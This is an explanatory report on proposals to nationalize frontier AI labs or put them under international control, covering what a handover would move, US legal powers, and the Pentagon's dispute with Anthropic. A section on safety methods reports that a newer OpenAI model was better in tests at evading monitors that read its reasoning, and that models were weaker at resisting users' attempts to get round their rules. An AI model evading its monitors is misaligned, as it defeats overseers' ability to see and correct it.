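# Should a leading AI lab's technology be handed to a government or the United Nations?

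## What is being proposed, and by whom?

A frontier lab is a company or institute that trains AI systems as capable, or nearly as capable, as any yet built. Most such labs are private American companies. Since 2023, politicians, researchers and several heads of these companies have argued that a government, or a group of governments, should own or control what the companies build. The proposals range from giving the public a share of the stock, with little else changed, to merging the labs into a single state program.

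Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Some supporters of public control expect superintelligence soon and want a state in charge before it arrives. Others regard AGI as a story told to investors and want public ownership for much the same reasons people give for publicly owned water or electricity.

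### What a lab has, and which labs lead

A trained AI system consists of model weights, an enormous set of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run the system. A lab also needs compute, which means chips, data centers and power, and it rents much of this from a few large cloud companies. It has the code it uses to train, test and serve its models, and staff who know how to make the next model. Those staff matter a lot because models age quickly. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, say a model is commercially useful for months, until a newer one appears.

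Which companies lead depends on the measure. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 first in its 27 October index with 58 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra second with 57. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, followed by Google's Gemini 4 Argon with 50. The best model in the open-weights class, which is for models whose weights anyone can download, scored 46, though its Chinese developer, Moonshot, had not yet released the weights.

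Users rank the companies differently. On Arena, people vote between answers without knowing which model wrote them. IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly table from a Chinese technology site, shows Google in Arena's first three places for the week of 23 to 29 November, with Meta tied on points for third and Anthropic in the rest of the top ten. OpenAI had no models in that general top ten but four in the top ten for web development. The highest-ranked Chinese model came 22nd in the general table. The site warns that these votes record preference more than ability, but they do show that "the leading lab" is not one fixed company.

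Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 30 November that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. A government that took over one of them would still have several private rivals close behind it, which is one reason some proposals cover the whole field.

### What a transfer can move

Transferring a lab's technology to a public body can mean giving that body ownership of the company, possession of the model weights, or the right to decide what the lab trains and releases. Often one of these is transferred without the others.

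Ownership brings a share of the profits and, where the shares carry votes, a say in who runs the company, but not necessarily anything more. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, recommends that states hold AI shares with the votes capped or suspended, so that the public receives money but does not direct the company. Possession can pass to someone else without any legal change, since a thief who copies the weights can run the model. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks it entirely possible that China's government is already stealing weights from American companies and so has fuller access to the best models than the US government does.

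In 2026, the US government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, a public version of Anthropic's most capable model, because officials believed they knew a way around its safeguards. Anthropic disputed that the problem justified so broad a measure. The company's ownership did not change and it kept the model's weights, but it temporarily lost the final decision over its own product. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* concludes from the episode that labs and governments now contend over authority more than over ownership. That seems right for the United States in 2026, and it is a reason to use the word "nationalization" carefully, since the word refers to a change of owner and doesn't specify who holds the weights or approves a release.

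### The degrees of public control

The options below are ordered by how far they move control from a company's own board, starting with rules for private companies and ending with the United Nations. The order does not reflect how strong the public body is, since a UN inspectorate could well have less power over a lab than a national ministry.

| Degree | What it means |
|---|---|
| Regulation | The law sets duties, such as tests and audits, for labs that stay private. |
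| Minority shares | The state holds part of a company's stock, with votes or without. |
| Binding orders | Officials compel or forbid a particular act, such as a release or a training run. |
| Nationalization | A national government takes ownership of a company or its assets. |
| Single national project | One government-directed program concentrates a country's frontier development. |
| Consortium of states | Several states jointly own and govern a project, inside or outside the UN system. |
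| UN body | An organ of the United Nations owns the technology or controls its use. |

Real arrangements can combine these categories. Some advocates want governments to hold golden shares, which Kim describes in *Why we need a TVA for AI*. These shares would give a government a veto when public safety is at risk, so they are ownership on paper but work like a binding order. Contracts, licenses, orders and minority shares can also add up to soft nationalization, or government control without full ownership.

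The Cairo Review expects the United States to take control of AI labs in stages. The government would first monitor the labs through reporting duties and model evaluations, then attach conditions to training runs and releases. Classified development, dependence on defense contracts and government direction of computing capacity would come next. The government would seize the labs outright only if all this failed or a crisis struck. The Review says China has less need to seize its labs because its government already steers them through registration rules, security reviews, procurement and the allocation of compute.

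Kalash goes further, arguing that nationalization "has already begun". He counts equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and dependence on public contracts as nationalization, and he finds the same impulse in India, Europe and the Gulf states. By this broad definition, almost every government with an AI policy is nationalizing something, so the word no longer distinguishes a state that buys a service from one that runs a lab.

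A government could also create a single national project without taking over the companies. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) describes a US government that monopolizes the computing power needed for frontier training. Nobody outside the project could then train a frontier model, so the effect could be close to nationalization even if shareholders still owned the companies.

International proposals are most often compared to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities to check that states do not use them to make weapons. An IAEA for AI would inspect labs that other people own. A UN body or a consortium that owned a lab would have to build and run the systems itself, which is a much larger job. People who call for "international control" do not always make clear which of the two they want.

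### Safety and legitimacy

Any of these arrangements might make AI safer without making it more legitimate, or the reverse.

Safety covers accidents, misuse, theft and war. The gravest accident is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways that people cannot reliably stop. Misuse means that people use a working system to cause harm. Anthropic gave this risk as its reason for offering its Mythos model only to selected companies and organizations, since a model that finds software flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers. A form of misuse that matters especially when the recipient is a state is a power seizure, in which an official, a faction or a company uses control of AI to take or keep power unlawfully. Theft means that a rival government or a criminal group obtains the model's weights. War is a risk because a state might attack to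 stop a rival's project, or use AI in a conflict that it would otherwise have avoided.

Legitimacy is the right to make decisions that bind others. One part of it is authorization, which means that the people affected, or their representatives, gave the body the power it uses. Accountability is a duty to explain decisions to someone who can question them and impose consequences. Fair procedure requires known rules that apply to everyone alike. A body that meets all these tests can still lose its legitimacy if its results are bad enough.

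The Fable 5 restriction shows why safety and legitimacy are separate questions. According to the Cairo Review, cloud providers, intelligence agencies, the White House and the company improvised the decision among themselves, and there was no settled rule about who had the authority to make it. Officials may have been right about the danger, but that alone would not make the decision legitimate.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) judges projects to build advanced AI by how safe they are and how prone to misuse, including misuse that concentrates power within a democracy. It holds that the resulting social changes may be deep enough to require democratic consent. It also reports that AI governance specialists disagree about which kind of actor would do best.

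### How the idea developed, 2023 to 2026

On 22 May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever set out their initial thoughts in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*. They suggested two ways to coordinate the leading developers. Major governments could set up a project that many existing efforts would join, or the world could agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year. They also expected a need for an authority like the IAEA to oversee any effort above a certain threshold of capability or computing resources. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies and open-source projects below the threshold would be exempt.

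The three founders wanted strong public oversight of the most powerful systems but admitted that they did not yet know how people around the world could democratically decide on the limits. The statement did not commit OpenAI to joining a joint project if governments created one.

A year later, in 2024, former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted in *Situational Awareness* (*IV. The Project*) that the US government would end up "at the helm", that the leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, and that a coalition of democracies would form around them. He expected this chiefly because he thought startups were unfit to guard a technology of such military importance. By July 2025, researchers were working on designs. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* took a government project as its starting point, while *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT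 for AI* combined national rules and inspections with a treaty against the spread of the technology and a US-led partnership of allied states and companies.

The question reached a wider public through a dispute over military use of AI. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons, and the Department of War blacklisted the company as a "supply chain risk". Hours later, OpenAI signed its own deal with the department. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal* (Kahn, 2026) reported on 2 March that Altman had spent part of the previous weekend answering questions about the deal on X. Futurism quoted him as saying there that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project".

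Altman's remark was about how AGI might best be built, not an offer to hand over OpenAI. He added that he did not know, and that such a project did not look very likely on the current course. Casey Newton, a technology journalist whom Futurism quotes, took Altman to oppose nationalization, at least for now. In the same period, Alex Karp, head of the defense software company Palantir, bluntly warned his industry that companies that threatened white-collar jobs and also refused to work with the military would bring nationalization on themselves.

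From June 2026 the argument was largely about public ownership of shares in AI companies. On 18 June Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to put half the stock of the largest AI companies into a public fund. His office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* presents the fund as a source of both dividends and shareholder votes. Roll Call (2026) judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. But President Trump had also proposed a government stake, whose size the White House did not disclose (Fortune, 2026), and OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government 5 percent. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026) mocked Republicans for embracing what they had denounced in Democrats.

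Later proposals called for taking over whole companies, not just parts of them. In August, Schneier and Nathan Sanders proposed that the United States turn OpenAI and Anthropic into public laboratories if investors let them fail. On 30 October, the journalist Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, called for nationalization without waiting for a failure, arguing that oligarchs should not hold a weapon of mass destruction.

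Meanwhile, the companies' heads had begun to ask for limits. Amodei published a call for oversight on 12 September. On 23 September, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic urged governments at the United Nations to cooperate on AI, as ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reported. Six days later, the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House.

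Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November. One of their new senators, Abdul El-Sayed, had backed a 50 percent public stake in the largest AI companies and an agency to evaluate models before release, according to The Business Times' *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally*. The result makes new laws more likely, but not easy to pass. Wiblin counts 56 Democratic senators and at least 250 representatives, short of the 67 and 290 needed to override a presidential veto.

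The heads of the labs spoke again on 30 November. Amodei asked for a legal power to block training and releases. Altman and Brockman, who in 2023 had suggested limiting how fast capability grows each year, now wanted limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people.

### The main positions

Those who would nationalize the labs include Ackerman, Schneier and Nathan Sanders (if the markets reject the companies). Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) also proposes nationalization, going beyond the half share in Bernie Sanders's bill.

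Most people who want to internationalize the technology propose joint rules or an alliance, and few propose a UN-owned lab. OpenAI's 2023 statement mentioned a project of major governments as one possibility, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* favors a partnership among allies. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, has called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed it, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios story. Such a pact would bind the labs without changing who owns them.

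Amodei and Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, would keep the labs private and regulate them. Khanna (2026) agrees in *Who should own AI?* and wants the state to act as referee instead of main player. The public appears to support this position. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, though this isn't evidence that they want the government to own a lab.

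Adam Thierer would leave the companies alone. He argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution brings the same calls for central control. The Cato Institute (2026) objects to both Sanders's and Trump's share plans as vehicles for state control. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, attacks even Amodei's proposals for regulation, arguing that their fixed costs would burden small developers more than large labs.

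Finally, some want development to stop. Representative Yassamin Ansari has called for a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, Common Dreams reported in *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. A September 2026 bill would write both into law. According to Heffernan's *Democrats' AI Spending Curtailment*, the pause would cover every system trained with 10^25 or more operations and last until a new federal department had its staff and safety rules in place, while the ban would be permanent. Bernie Sanders, who introduced the Senate version, also wants the public to own a 50 percent stake in the companies whose most advanced work the bill would halt. The two aims are compatible, since his office presents the public's shares as a means of slowing AI down.

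## What would have to change hands for the recipient to run and improve the technology?

A recipient would need only some of what the lab has to run its current model, but nearly all of it to build the next one. The table lists seven parts that a transfer could include.

| Part | Who has it now | Can the recipient copy it? | What the recipient could do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The lab | Yes, like any file | Nothing, unless it trained a model of its own |
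| Training and serving code | The lab | Yes, though it suits particular chips | Run the model with its own software, probably slowly |
| Training data | The lab holds the files, and others own rights in some of them | The files, but not the rights | Run and adjust the model, but not repeat its training |
| Compute | Mostly cloud companies | No | Store the model |
| Staff | Nobody | No | Keep the model running for a time |
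| Safety methods | The lab | The tools, but not the judgment behind them | Run a less guarded model |
| Supplier contracts | The lab and its suppliers | No | Use whatever chips it already has |

### Weights, code and data

The lab still has the weights after giving the recipient a copy, so a handover meant to put the public in sole charge would have to require the lab to delete its copies or stop using them. Each extra copy must also be protected from theft.

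The code is just as easy to copy but harder to use somewhere else. Labs tune their software to the chips they have, and an outsider may not know which chips those are. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found little public data on which developers train on which chips, though it links both OpenAI and Anthropic to more than one kind. A recipient with different chips would have to rewrite parts of the code. The model itself might help. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the new model helped engineers complete software migrations that were otherwise infeasible.

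Training code also carries the lab's methods, known in the field as algorithmic secrets. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, treats securing these secrets as a separate problem from securing the weights. Labs guard these secrets closely. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to Globaia, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster. A government that received only the weights would not have this information.

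A lab can hand over its training data, but it doesn't own all the rights to it, since publishers license some of the text and privacy terms cover users' conversations. The lab also keeps learning where its models fail from the people who use them every day. A recipient that withdrew the product from the market would lose most of that information.

### Chips that belong to someone else

A government that took over OpenAI or Anthropic would gain few chips. The research institute Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* that both companies own very little of the hardware they use. According to its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Epoch AI also estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle together control about two-thirds of the world's AI compute, up from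 around 60 percent at the start of 2024.

A state that bought Anthropic would therefore depend on Google, a direct competitor. It could keep the existing contracts if they allowed a change of owner, or negotiate new ones. The US president might also be able to order suppliers to cooperate. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) points to the Defense Production Act, which lets the executive make companies accept contracts for national defense, but notes that its use on this scale is contested. A foreign government or the UN would have no such power over American cloud companies.

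Google DeepMind and Meta's lab are different because their parent companies own enormous numbers of chips. But the parents use those chips for many things besides frontier AI, so a government that took only the lab would have to settle how many chips came with it.

Few states could supply the computers on their own. The US national laboratories have large clusters of suitable chips, but Epoch AI says these are used for traditional scientific computing as well as AI research. It also finds that companies own most of the projects that governments promote as "sovereign AI".

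The computing capacity needed also keeps rising. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity in 2025 and forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. If that meant 12 gigawatts, a public owner that froze capacity at the 2025 level would have about a sixth of what OpenAI had planned. It could still serve the old model to many people, but it would struggle to train a competitive new one. The UN's regular budget would cover little of the cost of that expansion.

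### Safety methods

Anthropic's public Claude Fable and its restricted Claude Mythos are the same underlying model. Anthropic says Fable differs in having strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, so at least some of the protection is separate from the model itself. A recipient that took the weights without the safeguards would have something closer to Mythos than to Fable, and would need its own staff to decide who may use the model.

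Safeguards also need adjusting for each new model. OpenAI changed the point at which GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller Sol refuse dangerous requests, after tests showed that both were worse than before at resisting users' attempts to get around their rules. The new Astra was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning than GPT-6 Astra, released about ten weeks earlier, as thezvi reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a newsletter review of OpenAI's safety documentation. A public lab that had inherited OpenAI's methods in September and then trained a stronger model could not have assumed that those methods still worked.

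Hastings-Woodhouse would have a government project retest its models at regular intervals and whenever training grew by a set factor. In 2025 that factor was two in OpenAI's own policy, four in Anthropic's and six in Google DeepMind's. The technical teams that work with a model would be the first to notice a new danger, so a project that lost them would also lose its earliest warning.

### Tacit knowledge

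Some of a lab's knowledge is tacit, meaning skill that its staff have not written down, and perhaps cannot, so people learn it mainly by working together. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* contrasts this with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and send to a stranger. A training script is explicit knowledge, but the ability to tell from an odd curve on the second day that a training run will fail is largely tacit.

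*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) is the best-known study of tacit knowledge in weapons work. The two sociologists drew on the historical record of how the bomb spread and on its designers' recollections, and concluded that tacit knowledge is crucial to designing nuclear weapons. If all design work stopped and no new generation learned the craft, the weapons would in a qualified sense be "uninvented", even though the physics remained in the textbooks. A country that started again later would partly have to reinvent the bomb rather than copy it.

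The physicists of the Manhattan Project badly misjudged the work, according to an article about the study in The Independent. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because he thought designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

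In a more recent case, involving vaccines, the owner's help seems to have mattered a great deal. In 2021 the World Health Organization set up a hub at Afrigen, a company in Cape Town, to develop an mRNA vaccine against Covid-19 and teach manufacturers in poorer countries to make it. Moderna had said that it would not enforce its Covid patents during the pandemic, but it did not teach Afrigen its process. Afrigen's scientists worked from public information and had made a laboratory-scale version of Moderna's vaccine by early 2022. By 2025 the hub still had no approved vaccine. Missing know-how explains only part of that, because trials take years and demand for Covid vaccines had collapsed. But when Moderna trained the Swiss manufacturer Lonza in 2020, Lonza was producing vaccine material within the year.

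Neither comparison fits AI exactly. Bomb plans and vaccine recipes are useless until someone makes the bomb or the vaccine, whereas copied weights work as soon as they are on suitable chips. So tacit knowledge matters less for running a model than for making the next one. Even there, it may not be a very high barrier, at least for experienced teams. Chinese developers have had no handover, yet according to Epoch AI their models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by more than 14. The developers may have learned something from the outputs of American models, which labs now try to prevent. But they also had large research staffs, which a new ministry or UN agency would not.

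### How fast a copy ages

Weights do not wear out, so a copy of GPT-5 will translate a document as well in ten years as it did in 2025. But it will quickly fall behind newer models.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many tests into one score, on a scale that puts GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 150. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 in September 2026. Scores shift by a point or so between editions of the index. A government that had copied GPT-5 at its release and never improved it would have been about 16 points behind after 13 months. In Epoch AI's published table, that is roughly the gap between the original GPT-4 and o1, the reasoning model OpenAI released 21 months later.

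By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 173.4 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 169.8, according to thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*. The GPT-5 copy's gap to the leader would then have widened to 23 points after 15 months, faster than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI has measured since September 2024.

Anyone can also download a model that is only a few months behind the best private ones. Kimi K3, an open-weights model from Moonshot, scored 157.3 in July 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro had passed that level in March, so on this comparison the open model was about four months behind. One comparison can't establish an average, but it suggests that a state's secret copy could be no more useful than a free model within months. Chinese models took somewhat longer to match GPT-5, since none in the table reached 150 until April 2026, eight months after GPT-5's release.

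Copies also become uneconomic as newer models do the same work for less money. GPT-6.2 Sol, released in November 2026, matched GPT-6 Astra's score at about 15 percent of the cost per task, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). That figure is based on OpenAI's prices rather than the cost of running the models, so the saving might be smaller for a government with its own copy.

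How much this matters depends on the use. For most everyday purposes, thezvi finds Fable 5.2 no better than Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5. A tax office could sort letters with an old model for years, but a defense agency could not rely on one that long if its opponents were looking for software flaws with a model 20 points better.

### Whether the staff would stay

A government that buys a company cannot make its employees stay. The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids forced labor, so researchers could resign the day after a takeover. Secrecy rules would limit what they could tell a new employer, but they would keep their skills.

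Pay would be an obvious reason for researchers to leave. The main US civil service pay scale stops a little below $200,000 a year. Senior researchers at the leading labs earn several times that, much of it in shares, and Altman said in 2025 that Meta had offered members of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The government could avoid the civil service scale by using contractors, as it does at most of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, where the scientists are not civil servants. But it also limits how much pay a contractor can charge to it, and that limit, roughly three times the civil service ceiling, would not match the best private offers. Congress could make an exception, but some public researchers would then earn far more than the president.

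Security clearances would exclude some researchers, because the United States normally grants them only to its own citizens and many of the labs' researchers come from abroad. Officials can make exceptions for people they especially want. Enrico Fermi led the team that built the first nuclear reactor in 1942 while he was still an Italian citizen and the United States was at war with Italy. But clearing hundreds of foreign researchers would take time, and they could not do the classified parts of their own work until they were cleared.

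There is little direct evidence of what researchers would do after a government takeover, but two disputes at private companies give some idea. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft, and the board reinstated him within days. They had a popular leader, a job offer from a rival and shares they were about to sell, and researchers at a nationalized lab might have none of these. In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a protest against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyze drone footage. Only about a dozen resigned, although Google let the contract lapse. Threats to leave are much more common than departures, unless another employer is ready to take everyone at once. A government that nationalized one lab and left its rivals private would create that situation.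 If it nationalized every domestic lab, researchers could still join foreign ones or retire.

AI would probably do part of the work of the engineers who left, but the recipient would still need people able to tell when it was wrong, and these are the people most likely to have other offers. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the institute's standard for an employee. However, research and data work at a small institute differs from training a frontier model, and OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" on its own scale for the ability to improve AI.

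### When a copy is enough

A one-time copy is enough when the recipient wants a fixed capability. An inspectorate could use one to test a model for dangerous abilities, and a ministry could use one to run a public service. Both would need rented chips, a small technical team and the lab's safeguards, and both could accept that the model would soon be out of date.

A law could also require labs to deposit every new model with a public body. The recipient would then stay current without doing its own research, but only as long as the labs stayed in business and kept improving their models. This would suit a government that wanted access or oversight, but not one that wanted to replace the labs.

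A national project, a consortium or a UN lab needs a working organization if it wants to decide how frontier AI develops by building it. Nationalizing a whole company is the quickest way to get one, because the teams, code and contracts arrive together, but the buyer keeps only the work and services that the staff and cloud companies agree to continue. A consortium or UN body that started from copied files would have to recruit a team and give it time to learn the craft while the private labs moved ahead. How long that would take is unknown. Barnett and Scher list how quickly an actor could reach a given level of AI from different starting points among their open research questions.

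## Could a government lawfully take over a lab, and at what price?

The US president can restrict and direct a private lab under existing law, but probably cannot take ownership of it without a new act of Congress. The Constitution would then require the government to pay the owners. At November 2026 prices, OpenAI and Anthropic together would cost about $3 trillion.

### What the existing powers allow

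The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make a company accept a government order and fill it ahead of other customers' orders. In March 2020 President Trump used it to order General Motors to make ventilators. The company keeps its factory, and the government pays for what it buys. Willful refusal is a crime punishable by at most a $10,000 fine and a year in prison. The original act also let the government requisition property, but Congress allowed that power to expire in 1953.

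It is unclear whether the act could force a lab to change its product. Under Commerce Department rules, a supplier can reject an order if it does not supply the item or if the buyer will not accept its usual terms of sale, unless the department directs otherwise. A lab could argue that a model without its safeguards is a product it has never sold. The government could reply that it wants the same model and objects only to a clause in the contract.

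The Military Selective Service Act lets the president order goods that Congress has authorized for the exclusive use of the armed forces, and take over the plant if its owner refuses to supply them. Congress wrote this provision in 1948 with factories and mines in mind. A lab would contest whether the provision covers a model running in another company's data center.

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president block transactions and freeze property in a declared emergency, but only if the threat comes largely from abroad and the property involves a foreign interest. The president could therefore use the act to stop a foreign buyer from acquiring a lab, but not to acquire one for the government. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the act does not authorize tariffs, which suggests that the justices will not read very large powers into its general wording.

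Export controls can restrict how a lab uses its own model, but they don't give the government a copy of the technology or the right to run the company. Under US rules, showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export, so a license requirement can stop a lab with many foreign researchers from using its model normally. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts export control decisions from the statute that companies normally use to challenge federal agencies in court.

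The government can also use any patented invention without the owner's permission, under section 1498 of Title 28 of the US Code. The owner can only sue for reasonable compensation. This works well for a drug whose formula is in the patent, but a lab's most valuable knowledge is secret, and section 1498 does not oblige anyone to reveal secrets or hand over files.

Eminent domain, the power to take private property for public use, comes closest to nationalization. The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" for what it takes. The power extends beyond land, and the Supreme Court treated trade secrets as property in Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto (1984) and applied the compensation requirement to raisins in Horne v. Department of Agriculture (2015). Courts interpret "public use" broadly, so a lab would be unlikely to win by arguing that national security does not qualify.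 But officials can use eminent domain only where a statute authorizes it, and no current statute plainly covers the forced purchase of an AI company.

Congress could pass a law authorizing a takeover. In 1916 it gave the president power to take over the railroads in wartime, and Woodrow Wilson used that power the following year. A similar law for AI could name the labs, choose the body that would run them and set a procedure for paying the owners, but it could not reduce the payment below what the Constitution requires. If it named only one company, that company might argue that Congress was punishing it without a trial. For now, such a law would need President Trump's signature.

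### Truman and the steel mills

On 8 April 1952, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. A national steel strike was hours away, and American troops were fighting in Korea. The companies' presidents were to keep running the mills for the government. Truman claimed this power as chief executive and commander in chief. He reported the seizure to Congress, which took no action. The companies sued, and on 2 June the Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer.

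Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president's power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and neither gave Truman that power. In 1947 Congress had considered giving the government a power of seizure in labor disputes and had rejected the idea. Later courts have relied heavily on Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the act goes against Congress's will.

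A president who seized a lab by order would argue that Congress has been silent, since it has never voted on such a seizure. The lab would answer that Congress has given the president a long list of lesser powers and let the power to requisition lapse. The lab seems to have the better argument, but winning might not help it much. The government held the steel mills for nearly eight weeks before the Court ruled, and then gave them back. In that time it could copy a lab's weights many times over, and a judge who ordered the copies deleted would have trouble checking that they all had been.

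### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon did not try to own Anthropic. It wanted to use the company's model, Claude, without the company's limits.

US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Defense Department agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These bans were purely contractual. Once a model was on the department's systems, Anthropic could not see how the military used it, alter it or shut it down. The military already had a working model, so the dispute was only about what it was permitted to do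 with it.

On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Judge Rita Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could not do any business with it. Hegseth did not use the Defense Production Act, so the courts never had to decide whether it would have worked.

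Hegseth based the formal designation on two statutes, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court. Section 3252 of Title 10, at issue in San Francisco, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, at issue in Washington, is broader and covers "any person" who may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product.

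In San Francisco, Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March. If the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, she wrote, it "could just stop using Claude" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it, which the First Amendment forbids, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a risk and that Hegseth had no authority to cut the company off from contractors' private business. The day after the designation, one of Hegseth's under secretaries had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a new contract.

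If that reasoning survives on appeal, a president who seized a lab soon after denouncing its chief executive would face the same First Amendment claim. Youngstown helped Anthropic less. The company argued that Trump had no power to order every agency to drop it, but Lin held that Anthropic had not shown he clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. Trump's order told agencies what not to buy, which is very different from the seizure of steel mills in Youngstown.

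The Washington court, the D.C. Circuit, was more favorable to the government and in April refused to suspend the exclusion while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a limited financial harm to one company against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. A court might be similarly reluctant to intervene if a lab challenged a wartime takeover.

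On 25 September the court upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as Anthropic manipulating the model under the 2018 act. The motive did not matter, and ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions". The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute, not Anthropic's public statements. That finding is hard to reconcile with Lin's findings on the same events.

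Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, because otherwise the government could blacklist any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction it disliked. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* similarly argues that, on the majority's reading, a software company might count as a risk simply because it can cut off customers who do not pay.

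The Pentagon can therefore bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but the ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government. The litigation continues. The government said it would appeal Lin's ruling (The Next Web, *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation*). Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the Washington case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to rehear it, because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

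*AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) sides with the Pentagon, objecting that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when its supplier keeps control over lawful uses. That concern about dependence is reasonable, but it is a reason to choose another supplier, which Lin's ruling expressly allows.

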